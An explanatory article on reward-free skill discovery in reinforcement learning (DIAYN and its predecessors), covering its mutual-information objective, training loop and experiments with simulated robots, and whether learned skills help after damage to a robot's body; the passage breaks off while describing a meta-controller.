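# Learning skills without reward, and how those skills fare when the agent's body is damaged

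## What is a skill, and how can an agent learn one without a reward?

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Normally a designer turns a task into a score, which the program learns to raise. In skill discovery there is no task. A robot, usually simulated, practises by itself and learns a collection of distinct behaviours, such as walking along different curves, hopping or flipping over, some of which may be useful later. The best-known method is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). One hope is that a robot with many ways of moving might still have one that works after a leg fails. Whether it does depends on what the robot has learned and what the damage changes.

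### The ant, its policy and its skills

Much of the research uses a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the manual page for a common version, describes a torso with four legs of two segments each and eight motorised hinges. The agent is the program that controls the robot. Twenty times per simulated second, it receives 105 numbers and sends back eight. The 105 numbers cover the torso's height and orientation, the joint angles, their velocities and the external forces on the body. By default, they don't include the ant's position on the floor. Each of the eight numbers sets the torque at one hinge, on a scale from −1 to 1.

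OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, gives the standard vocabulary. The *state* s is a complete description of the world at one moment. The ant's 105 numbers are strictly an *observation*, which may omit part of the state, but the literature often writes s for both. The *action* a is what the agent does, here the eight torques. The *transition dynamics* P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each possible next state s′. The ant's masses, the strength of its motors and the grip of the floor determine these probabilities. A *policy* π(a | s) is the rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network. Running a policy for one episode, up to 1,000 steps for the ant, produces a *trajectory* of states and actions. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and the *return* is the sum of rewards along the trajectory, often with later rewards discounted.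 States, actions, dynamics, reward and starting conditions together make up a *Markov decision process*.

Skill discovery gives the policy one more input, a *skill label* z, so the policy becomes π(a | s, z). A *skill* is the behaviour that the policy produces under one fixed value of z. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setup. The decision process has no reward, all the skills share a single network, and the method draws a label at random when an episode starts and keeps it until the episode ends. The label may be a whole number from 1 to D, each equally likely, or a vector from a normal distribution. For example, the same ant might walk left under z = 3 and roll onto its back under z = 7.

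Written out, the probability of a trajectory τ under label z is

p(τ | z) = μ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, z) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where μ is the distribution of starting states. Training adjusts only π. The factor P belongs to the body and the floor, and it enters at every step, so a network that nobody has touched can produce quite different motion once P changes.

### Why leave the reward out?

At each step, the ant's standard reward is its forward speed, plus 1 point if its torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre off the ground, minus half the squared size of its action, minus a much smaller multiple of the squared contact forces. Someone had to choose those weights, and the formula encourages only running forward. Rewarding the ant for turning in a circle would take another formula.

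Some rewards also need equipment or labour. In *DADS*, a Google post about a later skill-discovery method of that name, Sharma (2020) says that a robot's engineers may, for example, have to install sensors that detect how far a door has turned, or label the "goal" states by hand. This becomes untenable over a large number of tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues add that some environments give no reward until the agent happens to reach the goal, and others need a person to judge each attempt. In an unfamiliar environment, they say, it can also be hard to decide which tasks an agent should learn.

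These reasons are strongest when the tasks are many or unknown, and fairly weak for a robot with one job and an easy way to score it. Sharma concedes that without a reward the learning problem becomes "severely under-constrained", and that nothing guarantees the resulting behaviours will be useful to anyone.

A purely unsupervised method learns skills without any task reward. Instead, it uses an *intrinsic reward*, a number it computes from the agent's own experience. DIAYN and many related methods derive this number from mutual information.

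### Four skills and four rooms

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable. For a skill label it is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), and with natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = H(S) − H(S | Z).

Here H(Z | S) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the state is known. The two forms are always equal, which is useful because one is often much easier to estimate than the other.

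Suppose an ant starts in a hall with four rooms around it and has four equally likely skills. An observer who hasn't seen where the ant ends up has log 4 = 1.386 nats of uncertainty about which skill it used. If each skill always ends in a different room, seeing the room identifies the skill and removes all of that uncertainty. The mutual information between skill and room is then 1.386 nats, the maximum for four equally likely skills.

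If two of the skills end in the same room, half of all episodes finish there. In those episodes the observer must guess between two equally likely labels, an uncertainty of log 2 = 0.693 nats. Averaged over all episodes, the uncertainty is 0.347 nats, and the mutual information falls to 1.040. If instead every skill wandered into a room at random, the ant would visit all four rooms, but the mutual information would be zero because the room it reached would not depend on the label.

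When two skills coincide, a method can also raise the mutual information by leaving the behaviour alone and drawing each duplicated label half as often as each of the others. The agent then reaches the three rooms equally often, and the mutual information rises to log 3 = 1.099 nats. A method can therefore adjust the skills, the frequency of the labels, or both.

### From empowerment to Variational Intrinsic Control

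The idea of rewarding an agent for its influence on the world is older than deep learning's use of it. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, started from the complaint that designers must invent and tweak a utility function for each new case. They looked for something common to quite different goods: sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee, money for a person. Each means more options. Their measure, *empowerment*, is the largest mutual information that any choice of action sequences could achieve between those actions and what the agent's sensors read n steps later:

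empowerment = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), taken over all distributions of the actions.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, explain the intuition with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They also show that in a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, an ant that can reliably get to four rooms has an empowerment of log 4.

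This definition of empowerment assigns a value to a situation but does not give the agent a set of behaviours. An agent can compute what it could do without doing any of it. Empowerment was also hard to calculate, because the standard algorithm enumerates the possibilities, which is impractical for camera images or continuous joints. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, removed much of that obstacle with a lower bound. They replaced the quantity that is hard to compute, the true probability of an action sequence given its outcome, with a neural network's approximation, q. Errors in q can only push the estimate below the true mutual information, so training q to be more accurate tightens the bound. The calculation needs only samples of experience, not a model of the physics.

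*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) used the same bound to learn skills. It replaced the action sequence with an "option", a policy with its own stopping rule, and maximised the mutual information between the option and the state in which it ends. Its first algorithm repeatedly draws a label, lets the policy act until it stops, and has a second network, which later work calls the *discriminator*, guess the label from the final state. The intrinsic reward is log q − log p, where q is the probability the discriminator gave the correct label and p is the probability of drawing that label. One grid experiment used 30 equally likely labels, so a confident correct guess gives a reward of about log 30 = 3.40, a guess at chance level gives zero, and a confident mistake gives a large negative reward. The policy gets a high reward only if different labels lead to different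 final states.

The switch from action sequences to policies matters because an agent that commits to a sequence in advance cannot correct for a push. Gregor and colleagues compared the two on a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, where a random push followed each step, and converted the mutual information into an approximate count of reachable states. The agent could reach about 4.7 states with fixed sequences of 25 actions and about 45.9 with policies that based each action on its current position. A legged robot has to correct its balance constantly, so it is hard to imagine its skills being anything but policies.

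Those figures came from a second algorithm, which drops the explicit label and treats the action choices themselves as the option. The labelled version worked on small grids with simple linear functions but failed with neural networks until the researchers alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. It also discouraged exploration, because the discriminator has not yet learned to predict the label in unfamiliar states, so the reward there is low and the agent avoids them. Eysenbach and colleagues later used the labelled approach on simulated robots, with a fixed distribution over labels and a discriminator applied to every state instead of only the last one.

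### What changes when a leg fails

A change to a decision process can affect its starting states, its dynamics or its reward. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a single "context" variable that can set all three. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, separates task generalisation, where only the reward changes, from dynamics generalisation, where only the dynamics change. Damage to the agent's body falls under dynamics generalisation, because it alters what actions do while the states and actions keep the same form.

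| Change | States and actions | Dynamics | Reward | Example with the ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Same | Changed, through the body | Same | A hip motor goes dead |
| New task | Same | Same | Changed | Run backwards |
| New terrain | Same | Changed, through the surroundings | Same | The floor turns slippery |
| Different body | Changed | Changed | Same or changed | Six legs and twelve motors |

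A weak or dead motor changes the transition dynamics to P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, m(a)), where m scales the affected torque down to half or to zero. The policy still outputs eight numbers, but one of them has less effect or none. A locked joint is more complicated because it also changes the mechanics of the body.

An agent's success on new terrain is weak evidence that it will cope with damage to its body, even though both can be described as changes in dynamics. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, treats new gravity or friction as new dynamics under a fixed reward, and that description would fit a dead motor equally well. But a dead motor cuts the link between one output of the policy and the limb it used to move, wherever the robot goes, whereas a slippery floor leaves every motor working and changes the robot's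 contact with the ground.

A different body is a harder case, because a network with eight outputs cannot drive twelve motors. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) notes that states and actions could in general vary with the context, but assumes they do not. A missing leg counts as damage if the agent still receives its full observation and sends all eight torques, two of which have no effect, but as a different body if the experimenter deletes the leg's entries from the observation and action.

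Damage also weakens one of the arguments for learning without reward. After a leg fails, the robot's task is often still to keep walking, so the task is known and the state of the body is not. That may be why so many damage experiments use a *reward-plus-diversity method*, which trains skills to do a given task well and also to differ from one another. As motivation, Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) note in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* that damage to a leg may ruin a robot's fastest gait, while a slightly slower one, such as hopping on a single leg, would work as well as before. An ant that learned its skills without any task reward may have no such gait, so results from reward-plus-diversity methods do not automatically apply to reward-free ones.

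### Three ways to test an old skill

The strictest test, which Jeen calls *zero-shot*, runs an unmodified skill on the changed body and allows no practice attempts. It shows whether that particular behaviour still works after the change, and a skill that relies heavily on the dead leg probably won't.

*Few-shot selection* lets the robot try its existing skills on the changed body and keep the best, with no retraining. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use this test in *One Solution is Not All You Need* to evaluate SMERL, a method that trains skills using both a task reward and a diversity objective. The robot gets a budget of k episodes, runs each skill once and keeps the one with the highest return. The changes tested include an obstacle, a force on one joint and the failure of some motors. Only the motor failure is strictly damage, although the force on a joint comes close. Selection can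 succeed if just one skill still works. But scoring the trials requires a task reward, even if the skills were learned without one. One episode also gives only a noisy estimate of how well a skill performs.

*Further training* starts from an old skill and keeps adjusting the network's weights on the damaged body. Good performance at the end is weak evidence that the old skill helped, because a network trained from scratch might have learned to walk on three legs anyway. Comparing the two after the same amount of practice on the same damaged body gives a better measure of the old skill's contribution.

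## What does DIAYN maximise, and how does the algorithm run?

How a skill fares in these tests depends partly on what its training rewarded. DIAYN is purely unsupervised, so it gives no reward for walking, speed or staying upright. The agent earns reward when the discriminator can identify the current skill from the state the agent has reached. The method also favours skills whose actions are as random as possible while the skills remain distinguishable.

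### The objective

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the skill label to determine which states the agent visits. They also wanted an observer to tell skills apart by states rather than actions, since an observer can't see an action that changes nothing, such as a robot arm tightening its grip on a cup that doesn't move. Finally, they wanted each skill to act as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly but never enters states typical of another skill must stay well away from those states, so randomness should push the skills apart.

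Put together, these aims give the quantity

F = I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S),

where S is a state the agent visits, A is the action it takes there and Z is the skill label. I(S; Z) is the mutual information between label and state, which is high when the state gives the label away. H[A | S] is an observer's uncertainty about the action when the observer can see the state but not the label. I(A; Z | S) is the extra information about the label that the action would give to someone who already knows the state. It has a minus sign because skills should not differ merely in their actions.

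Two identities simplify this. The mutual information I(S; Z) equals H[Z] − H[Z | S], and I(A; Z | S) equals H[A | S] − H[A | S, Z]. After substitution, H[A | S] appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, which leaves

F = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z].

H[Z] is highest when all labels are equally likely. −H[Z | S] rises as the label becomes easier to infer from the state. H[A | S, Z] is the uncertainty about the action given both the state and the label, so it rewards randomness within each skill.

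Suppose two skills meet in the same state, where the agent can go only left or right. If one skill always goes left and the other always goes right, H[A | S] is log 2 = 0.693 nats, but the action fully identifies the skill, so the penalty I(A; Z | S) is also 0.693 and the two cancel. If both skills toss a coin, H[A | S] is still 0.693 and the penalty is zero. A difference in actions therefore helps the objective only if it leads to different states. For the ant, moving with different legs does count, because the discriminator's input includes the joint angles.

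### A lower bound from a guessing network

The term H[Z | S] is difficult to compute because it requires p(z | s), the true probability of each label given a state, which depends on how often every skill visits that state. Eysenbach and colleagues replace p(z | s) with the discriminator's estimate, q(z | s).

As in Mohamed and Rezende's bound for action sequences, which comes from Barber and Agakov, this replacement can only lower the objective. Since −H[Z | S] is the average of log p(z | s), the error is

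E[log p(z | s)] − E[log q(z | s)] = E[KL(p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s))] ≥ 0.

E denotes an average over labels and the states that the corresponding skills visit. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Hence

F ≥ G = H[A | S, Z] + E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)].

The gap between F and G is exactly this average divergence, as *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) notes.

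The gap can be large. If there are two equally likely skills and each state identifies one of them with a true probability of 0.9, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. A discriminator that always picks the more likely skill, but gives it a probability of only 0.6, yields an estimate of 0.142 nats, less than half the true value. The agent then receives less reward for equally distinct skills until the discriminator improves.

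Both networks learn to increase G, the discriminator by predicting the skill more accurately and the policy by reaching states that make the skill easier to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a cooperative game, unlike adversarial training, where one network gains when the other loses and learning is often unstable. They do not prove that training converges for simulated robots, and note that standard reinforcement learning with neural networks has no such proof either.

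### The reward for five skills

The part of G inside the average becomes the intrinsic reward. After each action, the agent receives

r = log q(z | s′) − log p(z),

where s′ is the state it has just reached and z is the label it is following. With five equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.2 and −log p(z) is log 5 = 1.61.

| Probability the discriminator gives the true skill | Reward at that step (nats) |
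|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.05 | −1.39 |

The reward can't exceed log 5, because the discriminator's probability can't exceed 1. The reward has no lower limit, because the logarithm falls indefinitely as the probability approaches zero. The reward grows more slowly as the probability rises: going from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.92, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.11. Once the probability reaches 1, making the skill more unusual adds no reward, and this ceiling affects how far the skills move.

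The ceiling grows only logarithmically with the number of skills. Eysenbach and colleagues used 50 skills in several experiments, which gives a ceiling of log 50 = 3.91 if all skills are equally likely.

DIAYN gives this reward at every step, while Variational Intrinsic Control gives it only at the end of the episode. DIAYN's policy therefore gets feedback throughout the episode, but each skill must be recognisable from a single state of the robot, because the discriminator's input is one state rather than a sequence. The discriminator could not distinguish two gaits that pass through exactly the same poses and velocities in a different order.

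### The training loop

Training starts with an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a label z at random, with every label equally likely, and put the robot in a starting state.
2. Let the policy choose an action from the current state and z, and run the simulator for one step.
3. Give the new state to the discriminator and compute the reward from the probability it assigns to z.
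4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward.
5. Update the discriminator to assign a higher probability to z in that state.
6. Return to step 2 with the same z until the episode ends, and then to step 1.

At the start, the skills behave much alike and the discriminator does little better than chance, so rewards are close to zero. But no two skills are identical. If the ant leans left slightly more often under z = 3, the discriminator starts to assign left-leaning states to label 3. Leaning left then raises the reward under z = 3 and lowers it under the other labels, so the difference grows. The method doesn't specify what label 3 should mean, and a second training run might well attach it to a different behaviour.

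The loop has changed little since 2018. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) still presents this reward as the common formulation. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the equally likely labels and the same bound, but uses several discriminators, each of which receives a different part of the observation and computes its own reward. It also adds small hand-set penalties for vertical bouncing, for rolling and pitching, and for high torque. These penalties don't specify a task, but they do reflect some human preferences about how the robot should move.

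### Soft actor-critic and the weight of 0.1

The intrinsic reward covers two of the three terms in G. The randomness term, H[A | S, Z], comes from the algorithm that updates the policy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it to maximise reward and entropy together:

J = Σₜ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ))].

The weight α, called the *temperature*, sets how much the randomness of the actions counts relative to the reward. As α approaches zero, the objective becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

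The *actor* is the policy. For continuous torques it can output a mean and a spread for each motor, from which the agent samples its action. The *critic* is a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total of future reward and weighted entropy to expect after taking action a in state s. Training makes its estimates consistent from one step to the next:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ V(s′), where V(s′) = E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)].

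Here γ is the discount, slightly below 1. The term −log π is large for actions the policy rarely chooses, and its average is the entropy. The algorithm then moves the actor towards a distribution that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α).

In a state with only two actions, the critic might rate one 0.1 higher than the other. The policy should then choose the better action about 73% of the time at α = 0.1, and about 52% of the time at α = 1. If the difference is 0.5, the figures are 99% and 62%. A small α therefore lets the agent follow clear advantages while still choosing more randomly between actions that are nearly as good as each other.

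Soft actor-critic also stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and keeps learning from them after the policy has changed. Many other algorithms need fresh experience for every update, which means collecting a lot of it when one network has to learn dozens of skills. Eysenbach and colleagues think this reuse is one likely reason DIAYN works on harder problems than its predecessors. Soft actor-critic also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overrate actions. DIAYN changes little in this design. It appends z to the state that each network receives and enlarges the hidden layers from 128 to 300 units. Eysenbach and colleagues found the larger layers necessary for learning many different skills.

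All the DIAYN experiments set α to 0.1. The algorithm therefore maximises a bound on I(S; Z) + 0.1 · H[A | S, Z], rather than on F, which gives the entropy a weight of 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this weight explicitly in the objective, as an adjustable coefficient on the entropy.

The value of α is a compromise found by trial. In one test, the agent steered a point around a two-dimensional box. With a small α, the skills travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unexplored. A larger α made them visit a wider variety of states. At still larger values, the skills became hard to tell apart. "Diversity Is All You Need" also tracks both parts of the objective while training 20 skills on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. The entropy soon levelled off, while the discriminator's score kept rising,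 so the skills continued to separate without becoming deterministic.

Soft actor-critic is sensitive to the choice of α. Haarnoja and colleagues found that rewards too small relative to α leave the policy almost uniformly random, while rewards too large make it nearly deterministic and prone to settle on a poor solution. With ordinary task rewards, the right scale differs between environments. DIAYN's reward for D skills has a maximum of log D on any robot, which probably helps a single α work across several robots. Later in 2018, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues removed the manual choice in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* by having the program adjust α until the average entropy meets a target.

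### Why the reward subtracts log p(z)

If all labels are equally likely, −log p(z) is a constant. Adding a constant to every reward cannot change which policy is best when every episode has the same length, so DIAYN could drop the term in that case. The term matters when the agent's behaviour can end the episode.

The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is such a case, because the standard version stops the episode when the robot falls. Suppose again that there are five skills and that the discriminator gives the true one a probability of 0.9 at every step. Without the subtraction, each step gives a reward of log 0.9 = −0.105, so a hopper that stays up for 1,000 steps collects about −105 and one that falls after 20 steps collects about −2. The best strategy would be to fall immediately. With the subtraction, each step gives about 1.504, so the totals become about 1,504 for the long episode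 and 30 for the short one.

Eysenbach and colleagues give a second justification for subtracting log p(z). They imagine that the episode never ends, and that the robot instead enters a final state where, for example, all its sensors are broken. From then on, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so log q equals log p(z). The subtraction makes the reward for each of these imaginary steps exactly zero, so stopping the simulation early doesn't change the total reward.

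The protection depends on the discriminator doing better than chance. If a skill's states look more like those of other skills, its reward is negative even with the subtraction, and the agent still gains by ending the episode early. This is most likely early in training. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest leaving out the subtracted term for tasks that should end as soon as possible, such as mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley.

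The subtraction gives the agent a reason to stay upright without any task reward, but only if falling ends the episode. Otherwise, a skill in which the agent lies on its back and twitches recognisably can earn as much as one in which it walks.

### Why the label distribution stays fixed

In its general form, Variational Intrinsic Control (Gregor et al.) learns how often to choose each label as well as learning the skills themselves. If a label earns a high reward, the agent chooses it more often. DIAYN keeps every label equally likely throughout training.

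For a finished set of skills, the learned distribution is the better choice, because it avoids wasting draws on duplicates. During training it starves the skills that most need practice. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the best distribution for a given policy and discriminator. They maximise Σ p(z)(ℓ(z) − log p(z)), where ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z | s) over the states that skill z visits, and obtain

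p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z)).

If exp(ℓ) is 0.9 for two of five skills and 0.3 for the other three, the formula gives each well-recognised skill one episode in three and each poorly recognised skill one in nine. The well-recognised skills then improve faster. The discriminator also sees fewer examples of the rare skills, so it assigns them lower probability, which lowers their scores and makes them rarer still. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages accumulating to those who already have them.

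They measured it with the *effective number of skills*, exp(H[Z]), which equals the number of labels when all are equally likely and approaches 1 as one label comes to dominate. On the half-cheetah with 50 labels, DIAYN's effective number stays at 50. When they let the label distribution adapt, the number fell by a factor of about ten. It also dropped sharply on mountain car and on the inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart. They ran three random seeds in each environment.

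The measurement shows that the learned distribution collapses, but it is little evidence about DIAYN's own skills. The effective number measures how evenly the program draws the labels, so a fixed distribution scores 50 by construction, even if all 50 labels produce the same behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues also built the rival by adding a learned distribution to DIAYN, so the comparison is not quite with the original method. Gregor and colleagues had themselves noted that the distribution could stay fixed, as it did in their experiment with 30 labels. A test in which the agent had to pick the skill closest to a given trajectory gives better evidence that the collapse does harm. Over 600 trajectories, the version with a learned distribution matched them less closely than DIAYN did.

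Equal sampling is inefficient because the program keeps practising skills that are already distinct and skills that are not yet ready to improve. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, tried to avoid both this inefficiency and the collapse. Their program favours the labels whose practice has recently most improved the discriminator's average performance across all skills. When practising a skill stops producing improvement, the program turns to others, so a skill's success doesn't keep attracting more practice. They repeated the comparison of effective numbers with 20 skills, three environments and five seeds, and their distribution did not collapse. On the half-cheetah, their skills also became distinguishable earlier than DIAYN's, though both methods eventually produced distinguishable skills. The evidence for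 faster learning is a visual comparison after 100 rounds of training, and Lintunen and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. Still, the result suggests that the collapse comes from rewarding labels for already being recognisable, rather than from learning a distribution.

### The best skills on a small grid

Eysenbach and colleagues could calculate which skills maximise the objective for a small grid, which nobody can do for simulated robots. Their grid has N × N cells, and the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is if it runs into an outer wall. There are two equally likely skills, one that moves around the top half and one that moves around the bottom half, and each spends equal time in every cell of its half.

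Without the entropy term, the even split is an optimum. Every cell belongs to only one skill, so H[Z | S] is zero and the objective equals H[Z] = log 2, the maximum for two skills. The main text of the paper's later version calls this the unique optimum, but the proof shows only that it is an optimum. Two skills that sat in opposite corners would also score log 2 because they would share no cells, so mutual information alone does not reward the agent for covering the grid.

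The entropy term does provide a reason. In most cells, the agent can choose all four moves equally often, for an entropy of log 4 = 1.386. Along the dividing line, one of the four would carry it into the other half, so it has to avoid that move. Eysenbach and colleagues credit those cells with three-quarters of log 4, or 1.040. (An agent choosing freely among three moves could reach log 3 = 1.099, so their figure is slightly cautious.) N of the N²/2 cells in each half lie along the line, which gives an average of

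H[A | S, Z] = log 4 · (1 − 1/(2N)).

The even split therefore comes within log(4)/(2N) of the best possible score, and the difference shrinks as the grid grows. On an 8 × 8 grid, the difference is 0.087 nats, out of a maximum of log 2 + log 4 = 2.079.

The two corner skills score lower because an agent can stay in a corner only by using the two moves that run into walls, which limits its entropy to log 2. On the 8 × 8 grid, with entropy at full weight, the corner skills score 1.386 in total and the half-grid skills 1.993. At DIAYN's entropy weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.762 and 0.823, so the half-grid skills still score higher, but by only 0.06 nats.

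The same reasoning favours short borders, because cells on a border lose some entropy. On a grid 4 cells wide and 10 long, a cut across the middle puts 4 of each skill's 20 cells on the border, and a cut along the length puts 10 there. The average entropy, calculated as before, is 1.317 for the short cut and 1.213 for the long one. If two rooms are joined by a narrow door, the shortest border runs through the doorway, so each skill gets a room. This result is attractive because a person would also divide the space by room.

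The proof assumes that the states visited in an episode match the skill's long-run distribution, which would hold if episodes lasted forever. It also uses the true probabilities p(z | s), so the discriminator makes no errors. It covers two skills, although Eysenbach and colleagues say the case of four is analogous. Real training breaks the first assumption, since every episode of the ant begins in nearly the same pose and all skills must share those early states. Some sharing does no harm. In another experiment, the agent started in a hallway that opened into a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway and separated in the room, because the algorithm maximises reward over the whole episode and can accept less reward early on in exchange for more later.

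Training may not find the best skills, even where they are known. With an ordinary task reward, the return is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state. In DIAYN the reward depends on the policy, and *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) shows that this makes the objective convex in those frequencies. Even with a perfect discriminator, maximising a convex function can end at a local peak, where every small change lowers the objective although a quite different set of skills would score higher.

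*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses an agent with two skills that doesn't know which of two sets of transition dynamics it is in. From the starting state, one action leads to a state that reveals the dynamics. Two other actions lead to two different states that reveal nothing, and the agent stays wherever it arrives. If both skills took the revealing action, they would end in the same state and the discriminator could not tell them apart. In any optimal pair, therefore, at most one skill takes that action, and the agent learns its dynamics in at most half of all episodes. The calculation assumes the exact objective and long-run state frequencies, not a trained discriminator. A dead motor is also an unknown fact about the dynamics, and DIAYN doesn't reward the agent for discovering it.

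## Which behaviours emerge from DIAYN, and what were they shown to be good for?

In the original experiments, simulated robots trained with DIAYN learned to run, hop, flip and fall over without a task reward. Eysenbach and colleagues then tried the skills on tasks that came with a reward or a demonstration. The robots were undamaged in all of these experiments.

### Six skills in a box

In the simplest experiment, the agent is a point in a two-dimensional box, and its six skills learned to move away from one another. Early in training, they all wander around the same area. Suppose that skill 1 happens to drift slightly east, so the discriminator gives label 1 a probability of 0.25 in eastern states, compared with 1/6 from guessing. Going east then earns log(0.25 × 6) = 0.41 nats per step under label 1. If label 2 has a probability of only 0.15 there, the same move earns −0.11 under label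 2. The difference then grows, as it did with the ant that leaned left. Once label 1 has a probability of 0.5 in the east, its reward there is 1.10.

Random actions give skills another reason to move outwards. Suppose the skills have divided the box into six equal wedges around the starting point. A skill on the centre line of its wedge, at distance d from the start, is d/2 from the nearest border. If its random actions typically knock it 0.1 units off course, then at a distance of 0.1 it often strays into a neighbouring wedge, where its reward is low or negative. At a distance of 1, the border is 0.5 away and the skill rarely crosses it. The skill could also avoid crossing by acting less randomly, but it would lose some of the entropy bonus.

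The hallway experiment showed that skills don't have to diverge immediately. Legged robots need skills that can start the same way, because a backflip and a forward jump may both begin with a crouch.

### What the robots learned

On the inverted pendulum, several skills kept the pole balanced. Some did so at different fixed points on the track, and others while swinging back and forth with different amplitudes and periods. On mountain car, most of the successful skills first reversed to gather speed, while others started forwards, rolled back and then turned to climb the hill. Some skills never reached the top. Eysenbach and colleagues scored the skills with each task's reward, which training had not used, and found that the scores became more varied as training went on.

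The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do backflips and flop onto its nose. In some skills the hopper hopped or stood for a whole episode, while in others it dived backwards or fell over at once. The ant walked in various directions, rotated in place and flipped onto its back. Most of its walks were curved, and none went straight along the axis that its benchmark rewards.

| Robot | Benchmark scores of DIAYN's skills | Typical scores after training on the benchmark reward |
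|---|---|---|
| Hopper | At least 1,000 for hopping or standing all episode; 100 to 1,000 for aggressive hops and backward dives; under 100 for falling at once | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Half-cheetah | About −100 for backflips, nose flops and running in place; much higher for running forwards; much lower for running backwards | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Ant | None above 1,000 | 700 to 2,000 |

A score of 1,000 on the hopper is not very demanding, because the benchmark gives a bonus for every step the robot stays up, and a hopper that only stands for 1,000 steps can reach it. An ant that does nothing scores nearly 1,000 for the same reason. The skills DIAYN learned for the ant scored less than that, since they used torque without making much progress in the rewarded direction. DIAYN therefore found good solutions to the half-cheetah and hopper benchmarks but not to the ant benchmark, and its results on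 the ant are weak in later work too.

Eysenbach and colleagues also scored every skill on three simple measures: running, jumping and moving away from the starting point. Some skills did well on each measure, while a single policy trained with VIME, a method that rewards exploration, did poorly on all three. The comparison favours DIAYN because it could use a different skill for each measure, while VIME had only one policy. Still, a user could make the same kind of few-shot selection for a new task, with the agent's body unchanged. The paper notes that it is often enough to try every skill and keep the one with the highest reward.

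The environment also affects which skills emerge. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained 20 DIAYN skills on the hopper from DeepMind Control, another collection of simulated robots. This hopper's episodes continue after a fall, and the eight skills they illustrate each went straight into a distinct static pose and stayed there. The researchers attribute this to the missing termination, which fits the earlier calculation, since a fallen hopper can keep collecting reward if the episode continues. But this hopper also has an extra joint and different observations, and they did not test DIAYN on the original hopper with only the termination removed. Termination is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DIAYN learned to run on the standard half-cheetah, whose episodes also continue after a fall.

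### Fine-tuning the best skill

For the first use, Eysenbach and colleagues picked the skill with the highest task reward and kept training it on that reward. On the half-cheetah, hopper and ant, they compared this with training the same network from random weights, averaging over five seeds. The pretrained networks learned faster and ended with at least as much reward. Copying the critic as well as the policy sped up learning further, even though the critic had learned to predict the intrinsic reward. For the best skill, that reward was close to the task reward.

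The comparison leaves out the steps spent on pretraining, so someone with a single task might finish sooner by training on it from the start. The benefit is more convincing if one round of pretraining serves many tasks, or if the agent can practise easily but rewards are hard to obtain, for example because a person has to judge each attempt. The selection step also uses some task reward, since every skill has to be tried.

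*CIC* (2022) later reported that skill-discovery methods like DIAYN did worse than other kinds of reward-free pretraining on a benchmark built on DeepMind Control. It attributes this to how these methods estimate mutual information, not to the objective itself.

All these experiments changed the reward but kept the dynamics the same, so they don't show whether a network that adapts quickly from running in an arc to running straight would also adapt quickly to a dead motor.

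### A controller that switches between skills

The second use keeps the skills fixed and trains another policy, the *meta-controller*, on the task reward to choose among them. The meta-controller receives the same observation as the skills, picks a skill and runs it for a fixed number of steps before picking again.

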